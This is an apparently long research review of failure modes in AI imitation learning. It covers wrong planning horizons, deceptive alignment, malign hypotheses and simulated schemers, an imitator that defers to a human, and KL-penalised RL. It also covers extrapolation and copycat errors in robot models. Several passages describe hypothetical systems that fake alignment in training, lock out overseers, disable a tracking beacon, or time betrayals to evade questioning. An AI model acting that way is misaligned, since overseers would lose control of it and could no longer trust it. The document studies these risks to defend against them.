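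They also object that the argument uses "competence" in two senses. The word means something like common sense and thoroughness when an imitator learns from careful human work, but it means seizing every available resource when the imitator acts. They write that no human has ever behaved in the second way, and that even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from a planner who takes over the world as a precaution.

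A messy learning system might still settle on the wrong explanation because it closely resembles the right one. Cohen and Hutter reply that training scores explanations by how well they fit the data, and that an advanced algorithm would probably make any small edit that improved the fit.

These answers work well against an imitator that plans with superhuman strength everywhere. It would play better chess and find better investments and quicker routes than the people in the records, so almost all of the training data would be evidence against it.

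They count less against a planner whose search is about as strong as a person's but whose goal has no limits. In an ordinary person's position, it might find much the same plans as an ambitious human, since neither could take over the world. It would behave very differently only when it had options that the people in the records lacked. The harbour imitator is like this. Its rule has no special exceptions and is shorter than the correct one. A small edit would fix the rule but would not improve the fit to the recorded decisions, so training does not favour it.

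Broad training data would help an imitator learn how far ahead people plan. Text by millions of people includes many choices that reveal this, such as decisions about saving, smoking and repairing roofs. If the model used a single planner for all these choices, evidence about roofs would also correct its behaviour in harbours. A planning limit learned in one subject might not carry over to another if the model learned a separate planner for each. Cohen and Hutter's reply is therefore strongest for a general imitator with one shared planner and weakest for a specialised one trained on narrow records, though a specialised imitator would usually be less able to threaten humanity.

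Cohen accepted that a slightly wrong goal might survive, but in the 2019 discussion he gave several reasons not to fear it. If an imitator could tell how its own values differed from people's, it would already contain an accurate model of people, and it would be simpler to use that model to predict them. He also argued that only an extreme error would make it model a human as someone who doesn't care at all whether other people live. These reasons make it unlikely that an imitator of many people would learn complete indifference to human life. The harbour error is smaller, because that imitator values profit just as the manager does and differs only in how many years of profit it counts.

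### Yudkowsky's argument from simulation

Yudkowsky argues that a good imitator must contain planning, whether or not planning is simple to learn. In a January 2023 post that Cohen and Hutter quote, he wrote that anything able to simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning must have the ability to do both somewhere inside it. Means-end reasoning is starting from a desired result and looking for steps that would bring it about.

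The claim is hard to deny when the human faces a new problem. A model can predict the solution to a familiar puzzle by recalling it, but to predict what a skilled person will write about a puzzle nobody has seen, it needs some process for finding the solution.

Yudkowsky also argues that a predictor may need more ability than the person it predicts. A writer could produce the line "8,633 = 89 × 97" by choosing two prime numbers and multiplying them, but a model predicting the line from left to right must factor 8,633, which is harder. Much text reports a result before the steps that led to it, so predicting the steps can require reasoning backwards from an end to its means, even if the writer only described what happened.

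Christiano replied that the difficulty of perfect prediction is weak evidence of what a model has learned by the time training stops. He imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player first sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the time by choosing at random. Similarly, a model can predict most text well without learning to factor large numbers. Yudkowsky's argument shows that training rewards abilities beyond those of the writers, but not that any particular model has acquired them.

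Cohen and Hutter's version of his argument adds a second step that is not in the quoted post. In this step, the means-end reasoning inside the imitator leads it to conclude that gaining control over humans would serve its ends, so it takes control.

They object that simulating people requires only human means-end reasoning, which they describe as fairly good but somewhat lazy. They see no reason that predicting events on Earth would require simulating a planner that uses every resource it can reach. They gave the same reply to Krueger, and it has the same strengths and gaps here.

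Their other objection is that a planning subroutine returns a plan but doesn't carry it out. A subroutine is a part of a program that takes inputs and returns an output. For planning, the inputs are a goal, a list of available actions and a description of how those actions affect the world, and the output is an action or a sequence of actions. Cohen and Hutter imagine a subroutine that plans how to manufacture computers, using keystrokes that can send emails and access a bank account. It returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something then sends the emails and spends the money. They say nobody has given a reason why any part of the imitator would do this.

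They accept that different inputs would be dangerous. A subroutine's output changes certain memory locations in the computer that runs it. If the subroutine's available actions were writing values into those same locations, returning a plan would also carry it out. But simulating a human never requires such inputs, because people don't act by writing values into the memory of the computer that simulates them.

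An imitator can contain a planner without being controlled by it. A novelist can work out in detail how a character would rob a bank without having any tendency to rob one. Similarly, an imitator that only writes text for people to read can compute a plan to predict what a character will do, without carrying out the plan itself.

### When software executes the imitator's outputs

The objection is much less reassuring when software executes the imitator's outputs, as it does in driving systems, robots, and language models that operate a computer. There, the imitator outputs the same kinds of actions that were available to the demonstrator, such as keystrokes or steering movements. If a planning subroutine receives the right inputs for simulating the demonstrator, it therefore returns actions that the surrounding software will execute, so the imitator needs no internal mechanism for carrying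 out the plan.

In the harbour, the imitator reads the log, and its copied planner calculates that locking out the port authority has the highest twenty-year total. The most probable next action is then the first step of the lockout, perhaps changing a password. The harbour's software executes that step and adds the result to the log. The imitator reads the new log and plans again with the same goal, so it can produce the next step without any memory of the earlier plan. If the port authority resets the password, the reset appears in the log, and the planner searches for another way to lock it out. The errors within a run would be coherent and amount to pursuit of a goal.

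Cohen and Hutter could still reply that such an imitator carries out the plans a human would make in its place. That may well be true, but it depends on how well the records show human goals and limits. When software executes the outputs, their objection about subroutines no longer adds much to the case for safety, which then depends on the argument from the whole dataset.

How often such runs occur depends on how much weight the imitator still gives the wrong planner. Suppose an idealised imitator weighs hypotheses by the rules of probability and treats its own past actions as further evidence about the demonstrator. Cohen noted in 2019 that drawing actions one after another from such an imitator is equivalent to drawing a single hypothesis and following it until a human next takes over. The share of runs that follow the wrong planner throughout is therefore equal to the weight on that planner.

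With three revealing records in the harbour data, that share is about one run in 60,000. If the lockout requires ten steps and the unlimited planner takes each with 99% probability, it completes the lockout in about 90% of those runs, or about 15,000 times in a billion runs overall. With ten revealing records, it would complete the lockout less than once in 10¹⁸ runs. Neural networks only roughly resemble this idealised imitator, and nobody knows the real weights, but the calculation shows how strongly the outcome depends on whether the records contain any decisions that expose the error.

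Language models that act on computers have usually been trained with RL as well. This weakens the argument from the whole dataset, because RL can strengthen plans that no human in the records would have made. The penalty meant to keep these models close to a base model may not prevent that. Cohen and colleagues show that when the base model is a predictor that weighs hypotheses by the rules of probability, the penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent's behavior.

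## The case that a hidden optimizer imitates well until a moment that matters

The harbour imitator goes wrong because its records never showed how far ahead the manager planned. An imitator could also go wrong because it contains an optimizer that predicts people accurately to serve some other goal. This is the second of Christiano's two routes. A malign hypothesis is a candidate model of the demonstrator that works this way, predicting well but erring on purpose at chosen moments.

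For example, a malign hypothesis about a cargo-ship pilot might match 10,000 recorded voyages exactly, then predict that the pilot will switch off the tracking beacon on the first voyage that carries gold. No number of ordinary voyages would expose it. If an imitator followed this hypothesis, its first error would be to switch off the beacon as part of a plan.

### Deceptive alignment in an imitator

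The 2019 paper by Hubinger and co-authors that introduced mesa-optimizers also describes deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples concern RL agents, so they write a version of the argument for imitators and then answer it.

In their version, training could find either of two networks that fit the training data equally well. One predicts what a person would do and outputs that. The other contains a subagent, a goal-directed part that controls the network's output. The subagent believes that it is part of a program in training, that training will alter it if the output is unlike a person's, and that later outputs will affect the world. It therefore protects its parameters and its goal by producing human-like output until training ends.

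Cohen and Hutter doubt that a subagent would form these beliefs. It exists only because it helps the network predict, which requires understanding only how its choices affect the current calculation. It has never observed its choices affecting anything outside the network. Believing that the world continues after the next training step, and that some future subagent counts as itself, would add complexity without improving any prediction.

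They also argue that training would gradually remove the subagent. The deceptive network must still have a part that computes what a person would do. During training the subagent merely approves that part's output, which requires no intelligence. The network would predict better if training replaced the subagent with a constant "yes" and used its parameters for something useful, such as recognising exceptions. The subagent could not stop this, because approval is the only choice that training doesn't penalize, and a single fixed choice gives it no way to control how training adjusts its many parameters.

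Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. The subagent might share parameters with the imitating part, for instance. Even then, they expect training to degrade the subagent, just as a network that can recognise both images and music would get worse at music if it were then trained only on images.

The subagent also wears away only if its parameters affect the loss. Gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't change a parameter if small changes to it don't affect any training output. A rule for when to stop imitating could consist of such parameters. But many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and would erode an idle rule. The reply therefore works well against a separate subagent that contributes nothing to prediction, but less well if the same planning both serves the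 hidden goal and predicts people.

### Simulated schemers

Christiano gave a stranger argument in 2016, which Cohen and Hutter restate. It concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in them. These beings might guess that a predictor is simulating them and reading its predictions from some place in their universe. They could put a copy of human behaviour there, which would keep their universe among the predictor's best explanations. They could then insert a mistake at a well-chosen moment, leading people to build an AI that serves the beings' interests.

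The argument is that the predictor should give serious weight to universes in which "intelligent beings promote their interests", because that description is short. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks this is possibly, rather than probably, correct for the advanced systems people will actually build.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler hypothesis explains the same data. The beings have to decide which world to copy, and Christiano suggests that they would choose at random among worlds that are important and exploitable. The simpler hypothesis is that the data come directly from a random world of this kind, with no beings involved. Both hypotheses must specify the world and where in it the data come from, so including the beings only makes the hypothesis longer. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with beings were simpler, people should also believe that a demon is feeding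 them their experiences.

Christiano disputed a similar step in 2021, in a discussion under Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He argued that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. He also suggested that a malign hypothesis might predict well by replacing the predictor's crude preference for short programs with better judgement, and so find the truth sooner. The beings would work out which worlds matter, and the predictor would penalise only the length of the short program that gave rise to them. The disagreement is therefore about whether an engineer could extract the beings' reasoning and use it as a shorter hypothesis. Christiano wrote that he spent most of his time on this kind of question.

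### A brain too complex to model exactly

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave a related argument in 2022 that does not depend on simulated universes. She considered an imitator large enough to represent a human brain. An exact model of the brain would be one of its hypotheses, but an extremely long one, so it would start with very little weight. But brains are not random, and someone who understood how they evolved could infer many of their features. A hypothesis containing an agent that reasons this way could therefore be shorter than the exact model.

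Suppose that describing a brain takes a billion bits, and that an agent could work out 1% of them from its knowledge of evolution, saving ten million bits. If describing the agent itself took one million bits, its hypothesis would be nine million bits shorter than the direct description of the brain and would start with 2^9,000,000 times the weight.

Kosoy also has to explain why the better reasoner would have goals. She relies on her own mathematical theories of learning, in which reasoning at this level cannot be fully separated from choosing actions. Someone who rejects that premise could accept the rest of the argument and expect a sophisticated predictor with no goals.

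Another participant objected that gradient descent is easy to describe but takes a huge amount of computation, and a trained network has much less available for each prediction. A hypothesis that has to learn better than the training process did may need more computation than a single run of the network allows. Kosoy answered that an optimizer would add little to the computation needed to emulate a brain, and that it need not resemble present machine learning. She could not name an ability that would mark the point where agent-like hypotheses start to win, but thought it very plausible that the language models of 2022 had not reached that point.

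### An imitator that asks for help

These arguments leave open how much weight malign hypotheses would have. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that would be safe even if some of its hypotheses were malign. It learns while it acts and can hand any decision to the demonstrator. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its candidate models by weight, which depends on each model's starting weight and on how well the model predicted the demonstrator's past choices.
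2. It keeps a top set, made up of every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The engineer chooses α, and a smaller α keeps more models.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

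Suppose the top set for the cargo ship contains both the true model of the pilot and the malign hypothesis, and the ship is carrying gold for the first time.

| Action | True model | Malign hypothesis | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the beacon on | 97% | 2% | 2% |
| Radio the harbour | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Switch the beacon off | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Ask the pilot | – | – | 95% |

The malign hypothesis can stop the imitator from acting, but it cannot make the imitator switch off the beacon. If it predicts that the pilot would switch the beacon off, the imitator will most likely ask the pilot what to do. If the pilot then keeps the beacon on, the true model's weight relative to the malign one rises by a factor of nearly 50.

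The guarantee requires the true model to be among the candidates and to stay in the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove that a true model with starting weight w stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, that probability is at least 99%. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action itself than the demonstrator would be.

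The demonstrator might still choose a bad action when asked. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the total chance of any action at that step is at most 1 + θ times its chance with the demonstrator in control. Over 100 steps with θ never above 1%, a bad sequence of actions would be at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely as with the demonstrator in control, so the imitator's errors could hardly build up into a plan that the demonstrator would never carry out.

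An imitator that asked at every step would be safe but useless, so Cohen and colleagues also limit how often theirs asks. They prove that the expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is at most A(24/w + 12)/α³, where A is the number of available actions. This allows infinitely many questions, as long as they become rarer. For instance, an imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy a limit of this kind, and would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and 63,000 in its first billion.

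Their main theorem limits the chance of any bad event within t steps, given its chance P with the demonstrator in control throughout. It assumes that the surroundings respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Writing s for the limit on the sum of θ³, and leaving out smaller terms, the bound for very small P is

t² · s / (ln(1/P))³.

The bound approaches zero as P does, but extremely slowly. With two actions and the values of w and α above, s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. Over 1,000 steps, the bound rules something out only when it falls below 1, which requires P to be less than about one in 10 to the power of 158 million. The theorem shows that safe imitation of this kind is possible in principle, but the bound gives no practical assurance except about things the demonstrator would essentially never do. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and suspect that better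 bounds may exist.

A small simulation gave much better results than the bounds. The imitator learned only by copying a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It had about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it needed help with roughly 4% of its recommendations. But none of its candidate models was designed to betray the agent at a chosen moment, so the simulation tested how quickly the imitator learns and not how well it resists a malign hypothesis.

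The theorem covers rare dangers whose probability nobody knows in advance. Kosoy had earlier designed an RL agent that hands control to a human adviser when it is unsure. Cohen asked her whether that agent might fall into a trap with any probability at all if the adviser fell into it one time in a billion. She agreed that it might, because her proof assumed the adviser never takes an unsafe action, but she said it was straightforward to allow a small known probability of one. She said the two systems differ in this way because her agent has to achieve nearly the best possible result, which its adviser doesn't, whereas an imitator only has to match its demonstrator.

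Setting α too high can remove the protection. Koen Holtman, another participant in the 2021 discussion, imagined ten billion candidate models with equal weights and an α of 1/10,000. The top set would hold only 10,000 models and would probably exclude the true one. If all 10,000 were malign and betrayed the demonstrator at the same moment, their predictions would agree, so the imitator would carry out the betrayal without asking the demonstrator. An α below one in ten billion would put every candidate in the top set. The engineer therefore has to estimate the true model's starting weight, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to do that.

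### What asking would cost

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano's main concern was the number of questions. He imagined N hypotheses about a human, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one of these decisions, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a different bad hypothesis predicts a wrong action, while the rest predict the correct one.

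With N = 1,000, the hypotheses therefore start out split 999 to 1 on every decision, and in one case the one that disagrees is correct, so the imitator has to ask about all 1,000 decisions. If the hypotheses began with equal weight, the number of questions is 1 divided by the weight of the correct hypothesis. Christiano thought the true weight of a correct model of a person was probably less than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

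Cohen accepted the conclusion for this case but considered it unrealistic. He expected each paragraph of ordinary text to eliminate at least half of the competing models, so the number of questions would at first grow only with log(1/weight). The slow phase would begin later, when every remaining competitor could predict the human correctly and made only deliberate errors.

Kosoy then sketched an algorithm that uses this. She assumed two possible actions, 0 and 1, and that each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. Let ε be an upper limit on the total starting weight of all malign hypotheses, and δ a lower limit on the starting weight of the true one. The algorithm discards every hypothesis with a starting weight below δ. At each decision, it compares the total starting weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 with that of those that predict 1. If one side leads by more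 than ε, or the other side has no weight, it takes the leading side's action. Otherwise it asks the human and eliminates every hypothesis that was wrong.

A lead of more than ε is safe because the malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, so the same action would have won without them. Kosoy assumed that any predictor without malign hypotheses is safe and that asking never makes things worse.

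While much more than ε of the total weight remains, the algorithm makes a query only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the remaining weight. After roughly log₂(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is comparable to ε. Each remaining candidate has a weight of at least δ, so there are at most about ε/δ of them, and each further query eliminates at least one. The total is therefore at most about log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries.

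With ε = 1/1,000 and δ = 1/1,000,000, the early phase takes about 10 questions and the later phase about 1,000. If the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 had a combined weight of 0.3 and those that predict 1 had 0.05, the algorithm would choose 0 without asking. With weights of 0.0008 and 0.0003, the difference would be only 0.0005, so it would ask. An answer of 1 would then eliminate nearly three-quarters of the remaining weight.

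Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for a human who always acts predictably. If the human acts partly at random, a malign hypothesis could shift probabilities only slightly, and he expected the number of questions to grow with (ε/δ)² instead. The table applies both estimates with ε = 1/1,000.

| ε/δ | Questions in the early phase | Later phase, predictable human | Later phase, partly random human |
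|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 10 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He reasoned that a model might be a trillion bits long, and that it would then not be surprising if the honest version took 100 bits more than a malign one. Those 100 bits are one ten-billionth of the model's length, but each bit doubles the ratio. At a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, a human who answered a billion questions a second would need about 40 trillion years to reach the smaller figure in the last row.

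Cohen guessed that the honest model would be shorter because it only has to compute what the human would do, while a malign model also has to compute when to betray. Christiano replied with his point about short programs that generate longer ones. The same disagreement appears in the argument about simulated schemers, and the practical value of Kosoy's algorithm depends on how it is resolved.

One question is enough to stop a heavily weighted malign hypothesis from betraying the human, as Cohen noted. More questions are needed when many malign hypotheses betray at different times. Christiano thought that if one malign model were 100 bits shorter than the honest one, about 2¹⁰⁰ malign models would be shorter than the honest one, since anyone could add bits to the shortest. If the extra bits did nothing, all these copies would behave identically, and the same question would stop them all. Extra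 bits would add questions only if they changed when or how a model betrayed the human.

Cohen also expected, without a proof, that many betrayals would fall at the same few important moments, when a false prediction would have the largest effect, so one question could eliminate many models. Spreading out the betrayals would help malign models in general by using up the human's patience, but no single model would gain from betraying early. Christiano, who had no proof either, answered that a competent model would avoid a moment when a question was nearly certain and pick one when a question was less likely. He argued that if a billion competent malign models faced a human willing to answer a billion questions, people would lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity for betrayal was worth.

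### Applying the method to neural networks

Cohen and Kosoy's algorithms compare many hypotheses at every step, whereas ordinary training produces one network. Christiano thought training resembles a search for the single best hypothesis, so keeping all the plausible ones could multiply the computation needed to run the system by ε/δ. He also worried many cautious systems might stop to ask at the same time, when people needed them to act.

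Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process probably make highly correlated errors. If they all had the same wrong goal, they would agree on a harmful action and no one would be consulted. Cohen agreed that such an ensemble could have correlated errors and said he claimed a solution only for idealised reasoning by the rules of probability.

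Kosoy mentioned two further gaps. A series of actions might be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless hypothesis. A malign hypothesis might also affect the world through the physical side effects of computing it, such as heat or radio signals, which no rule about choosing actions would prevent.

### An optimizer that stays close to an imitator

The penalty that keeps an RL system close to its base model uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how much evidence, on average, an observer watching the system's actions would gain that they came from the system rather than the base model.

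In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that a system can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person being imitated. Suppose a pilot never switches off the beacon, but an imitator uncertain of this gives the action a probability of 1 in 1,000. A system that copies the imitator exactly is at distance zero from the imitator but at infinite distance from the pilot, because it sometimes does something the pilot never would.

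Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose the ship crosses the 80th parallel for the first time. Every hypothesis about the pilot has a twin that makes the same predictions until the crossing and afterwards predicts actions aimed at maximising some reward. Describing the crossing, the reward, a target score and a search for actions that reach it takes Δ extra bits, so the twin starts with 2^−Δ times the original's weight. As in the harbour, records for which both make the same predictions don't change that ratio.

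The imitator cannot rule out simple behaviour in a situation it has never seen, so it has to leave at least about 2^−Δ of its weight on reward-maximising behaviour after the crossing, even if the pilot would never behave that way. Cohen and colleagues prove that a system trained to maximise the reward can adopt a nearly optimal plan with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits, however long it follows the plan.

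If Δ were 1,000 bits, a pure imitator would follow such a twin about once in 10³⁰¹ runs. An RL optimizer could seek it out and follow it every time for a one-off penalty of 1,000 bits, which averages 0.001 bits per step over a million steps.

More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has never happened before takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in an adult's past month with the simplest one in a baby's second month of life. They also note that self-driving cars keep encountering road conditions absent from enormous datasets.

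To test whether anything similar happens in practice, they had Mixtral-8x7B, a base model trained only to predict text, play a student in a written conversation. A second system, trained by RL on top of the same base model, played the teacher and earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Each teacher had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 10 nats, a teacher can do with certainty something the base model would do once in about 22,000 conversations.

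The teachers with 20 nats learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with an empty message, which the rating program scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so continuing used little of the budget. Teachers with 10 nats did this less reliably. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. When they made the conversations longer without increasing the total budget, empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

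The language model GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat teacher about 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat teacher about 85% of the time. These figures come from three runs at each budget, after the team discarded a fourth run that reached a much lower reward.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that RL amplified a simple behaviour to which the base model gave a low but nonzero probability. It does not show a hidden optimizer inside the base model, and silence is not a dangerous plan. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, silence was simple for reasons other than earning the most reward, so the experiment did not test the theorem's claim that maximising reward is itself a simple behaviour.

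Cohen and colleagues propose restraining the optimizer with the imitator that asks for help. While the true model stays in its top set, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so an optimizer within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. If the pilot would never switch off the beacon, the imitator gives that action zero probability, and no finite budget allows it. The optimizer must sometimes stop and ask a human, however, and Cohen and colleagues do not know a practical way to approximate such an imitator. An ensemble of networks might be a step towards one, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

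## Two middle views: errors as fixed biases and errors as a change of character

An imitator's errors can also fall between random slips and the pursuit of hidden goals. It may have learned a rule that fits the recordings and keep applying it where it no longer works, so its errors repeat but serve no goal. A model that has learned to write like many kinds of people may also respond to an odd input by writing like the wrong kind of person, in which case its errors serve whatever aims that character has.

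### Drifting towards one answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found, in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, that as inputs became less familiar, neural networks' answers often drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a network that sorts pictures, it is the share of each label in the training data. If a tenth of the training pictures show cars, the probability the network gives to "car" tends towards about a tenth, whatever the unfamiliar picture shows. Many researchers had assumed that networks give erratic and overconfident answers to such inputs.

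The team trained the networks on labelled examples from eight sets of images or text, without RL. It then tested them on altered material, such as sketches in place of photographs, blurred faces, and product reviews by new customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, the team trained a simple classifier to tell its items from the training items. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell them apart, and a score of 1 meant it always could. The higher the score, the closer the networks' answers came to the constant, and this trend held for three loss functions.

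Each layer of a network multiplies the signal it receives by learned weights and then adds fixed numbers. Training tunes the weights to a small set of patterns in the familiar data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed numbers largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues found that in trained networks these numbers alone produce roughly the constant answer.

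An imitator that behaved this way would fall back on the demonstrator's average behaviour. If a ship's pilot holds course in 97% of the recorded steps, turns to port in 2% and turns to starboard in 1%, the imitator would drift towards those percentages in an unfamiliar fog. If a reef lay ahead and the ship had 20 steps in which to turn to port, it would have about a two in three chance of never doing so. The ship might well run aground, but the drift would not help the imitator steal the cargo, because each step of the theft, such as switching off the tracking beacon, would become about as rare as it is in the recordings overall.

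Whether the constant is a cautious choice depends on the training loss. Kang and colleagues set up a game in which a network sorts pictures into ten classes. It earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 4 for a wrong one, and scores 0 if it declines to answer. One network learned to predict the score of each option. A guess made without looking at the picture has an expected score of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.5, so the constant favours declining. As the pictures became noisier, this network declined more often. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right class, never declined, because no training example had "decline" as its right answer. Like the ordinary classifier, a pure imitator falls back on caution only if its demonstrator was often cautious.

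The drift also has exceptions. Images designed to fool a network pushed its answers away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did too, and it made an age-estimating network give higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They left imitation over many steps to future work, so the ship example goes beyond what they tested.

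Language models show a similar drift, and engineers can choose where it leads. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. In one test, the model learned to answer multiple-choice questions by imitation alone. Of the questions the base model did badly on, the training set included only those whose right answer was B or C. When the fine-tuned model met other unfamiliar questions, its answers approached an even split between B and C. When all four letters were equally common as right answers to the unfamiliar training questions, the model's answers approached an even split among the four.

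The same team taught models to answer "I don't know". When the team assigned this label to unfamiliar training questions, the model gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Unfamiliarity made no difference when the team assigned the same number of labels at random. The fallback answer therefore depends more on what the model learned to do with unfamiliar questions than on the average across all its training questions.

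In separate runs with RL, the reward determined the model's fallback. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When declining also lost 3 points, a random guess among four options scored better, at −1.75 points on average, and the model drifted towards guessing. When declining lost no points, it drifted towards declining.

Some networks don't settle on a constant. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to square numbers between −3 and 3. Outside that range, a common type of network continues in a straight line. If its slope at the edge is about 6, it gives about 27 for the square of 6 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing farther out. Another network, built from a component standard in language models, returned about 1,100 for the square of 200 instead of 40,000. Rocha and colleagues accept the 2023 result for networks with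 many inputs and with outputs that cannot grow without limit, such as probabilities. They expect runaway answers from networks whose outputs have no such limit and whose internal signals are not rescaled. A language model choosing among tokens has limited outputs, but a controller that computes a motor force from a few sensors may not.

Neither a constant nor a straight line is evidence of goal pursuit. Rocha and colleagues add that the constant can be more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than a wildly wrong one.

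### Cues that only accompany the action

An imitator can also respond to the wrong part of a situation. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car that learns to drive from camera images, which include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so the imitator learns to brake when the light is on. But on the road, the light comes on only if the imitator brakes, so it never starts braking. If an engineer covers the dashboard, the imitator has to rely on pedestrians and other cars, and it drives well.

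Ordinary testing can miss this error, because a driver usually keeps doing what they were doing a moment earlier. If the driver changes action at one step in a hundred, an imitator that repeats the previous action matches the driver on 99% of the recorded steps, but it cannot start or stop braking by itself. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, a 2020 paper, calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

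De Haan and colleagues tested the idea with behavioural cloning on five simulated tasks, including a one-legged hopping robot and the video game Pong. For each task, one imitator saw the ordinary input and another also saw the previous action, which in the video games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both learned to predict the demonstrator almost perfectly on recordings kept back from training. When they acted on their own, the imitators with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, the imitator with the extra number played worse even though it predicted the demonstrator better.

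De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Wang and co-authors, who trained two imitators to drive in the realistic video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one was given the car's recent path.

| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
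| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The imitator that predicted the demonstrator better drove about half as far. The collision figures vary so much that they are weaker evidence than the distance.

To remove the confusion, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any chosen subset of the cues, then searched for the subset that worked. In one version, they asked the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the choice of subset most changed the network's action. In another, they ran the network in the game with different subsets and compared the total rewards, which goes beyond pure imitation. On the two simplest tasks, the reward version needed only tens of trial runs.

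Newer and larger imitators still make this kind of error. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them, OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5, which had learned their movements from demonstrations. All three succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks whose test scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes.

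Zhou and colleagues then changed the scenes. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm went to the usual spot and closed on empty air. An instruction made of random letters produced nearly the same movements as the real one. Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and pi0 when the team moved objects more than a small distance. The stronger pi0.5 tolerated about twice that distance, and on one group of tasks it still succeeded 38% of the time with objects moved.

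*LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result for training loss. It compared a robot model that received written instructions with one that saw only the images. After training on two large collections of real demonstrations, the image-only model had a loss of 0.13, not far above the other model's 0.08, because it could often infer the task from the scene. But in an unfamiliar simulator, the image-only model succeeded almost 0% of the time.

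More recordings help only if they break the link between the cue and the action. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) makes this point about robot data in general. *CUPID* (2025) describes a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, sideways pulls mostly happened against a white background, and the robot came to rely on the colour. After the engineers removed the demonstrations that caused failures, the robot succeeded in 84% of tests against the white background. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) instead changes what the network learns to predict internally. With this method, performance still fell when the camera, lighting or background changed, but by less.

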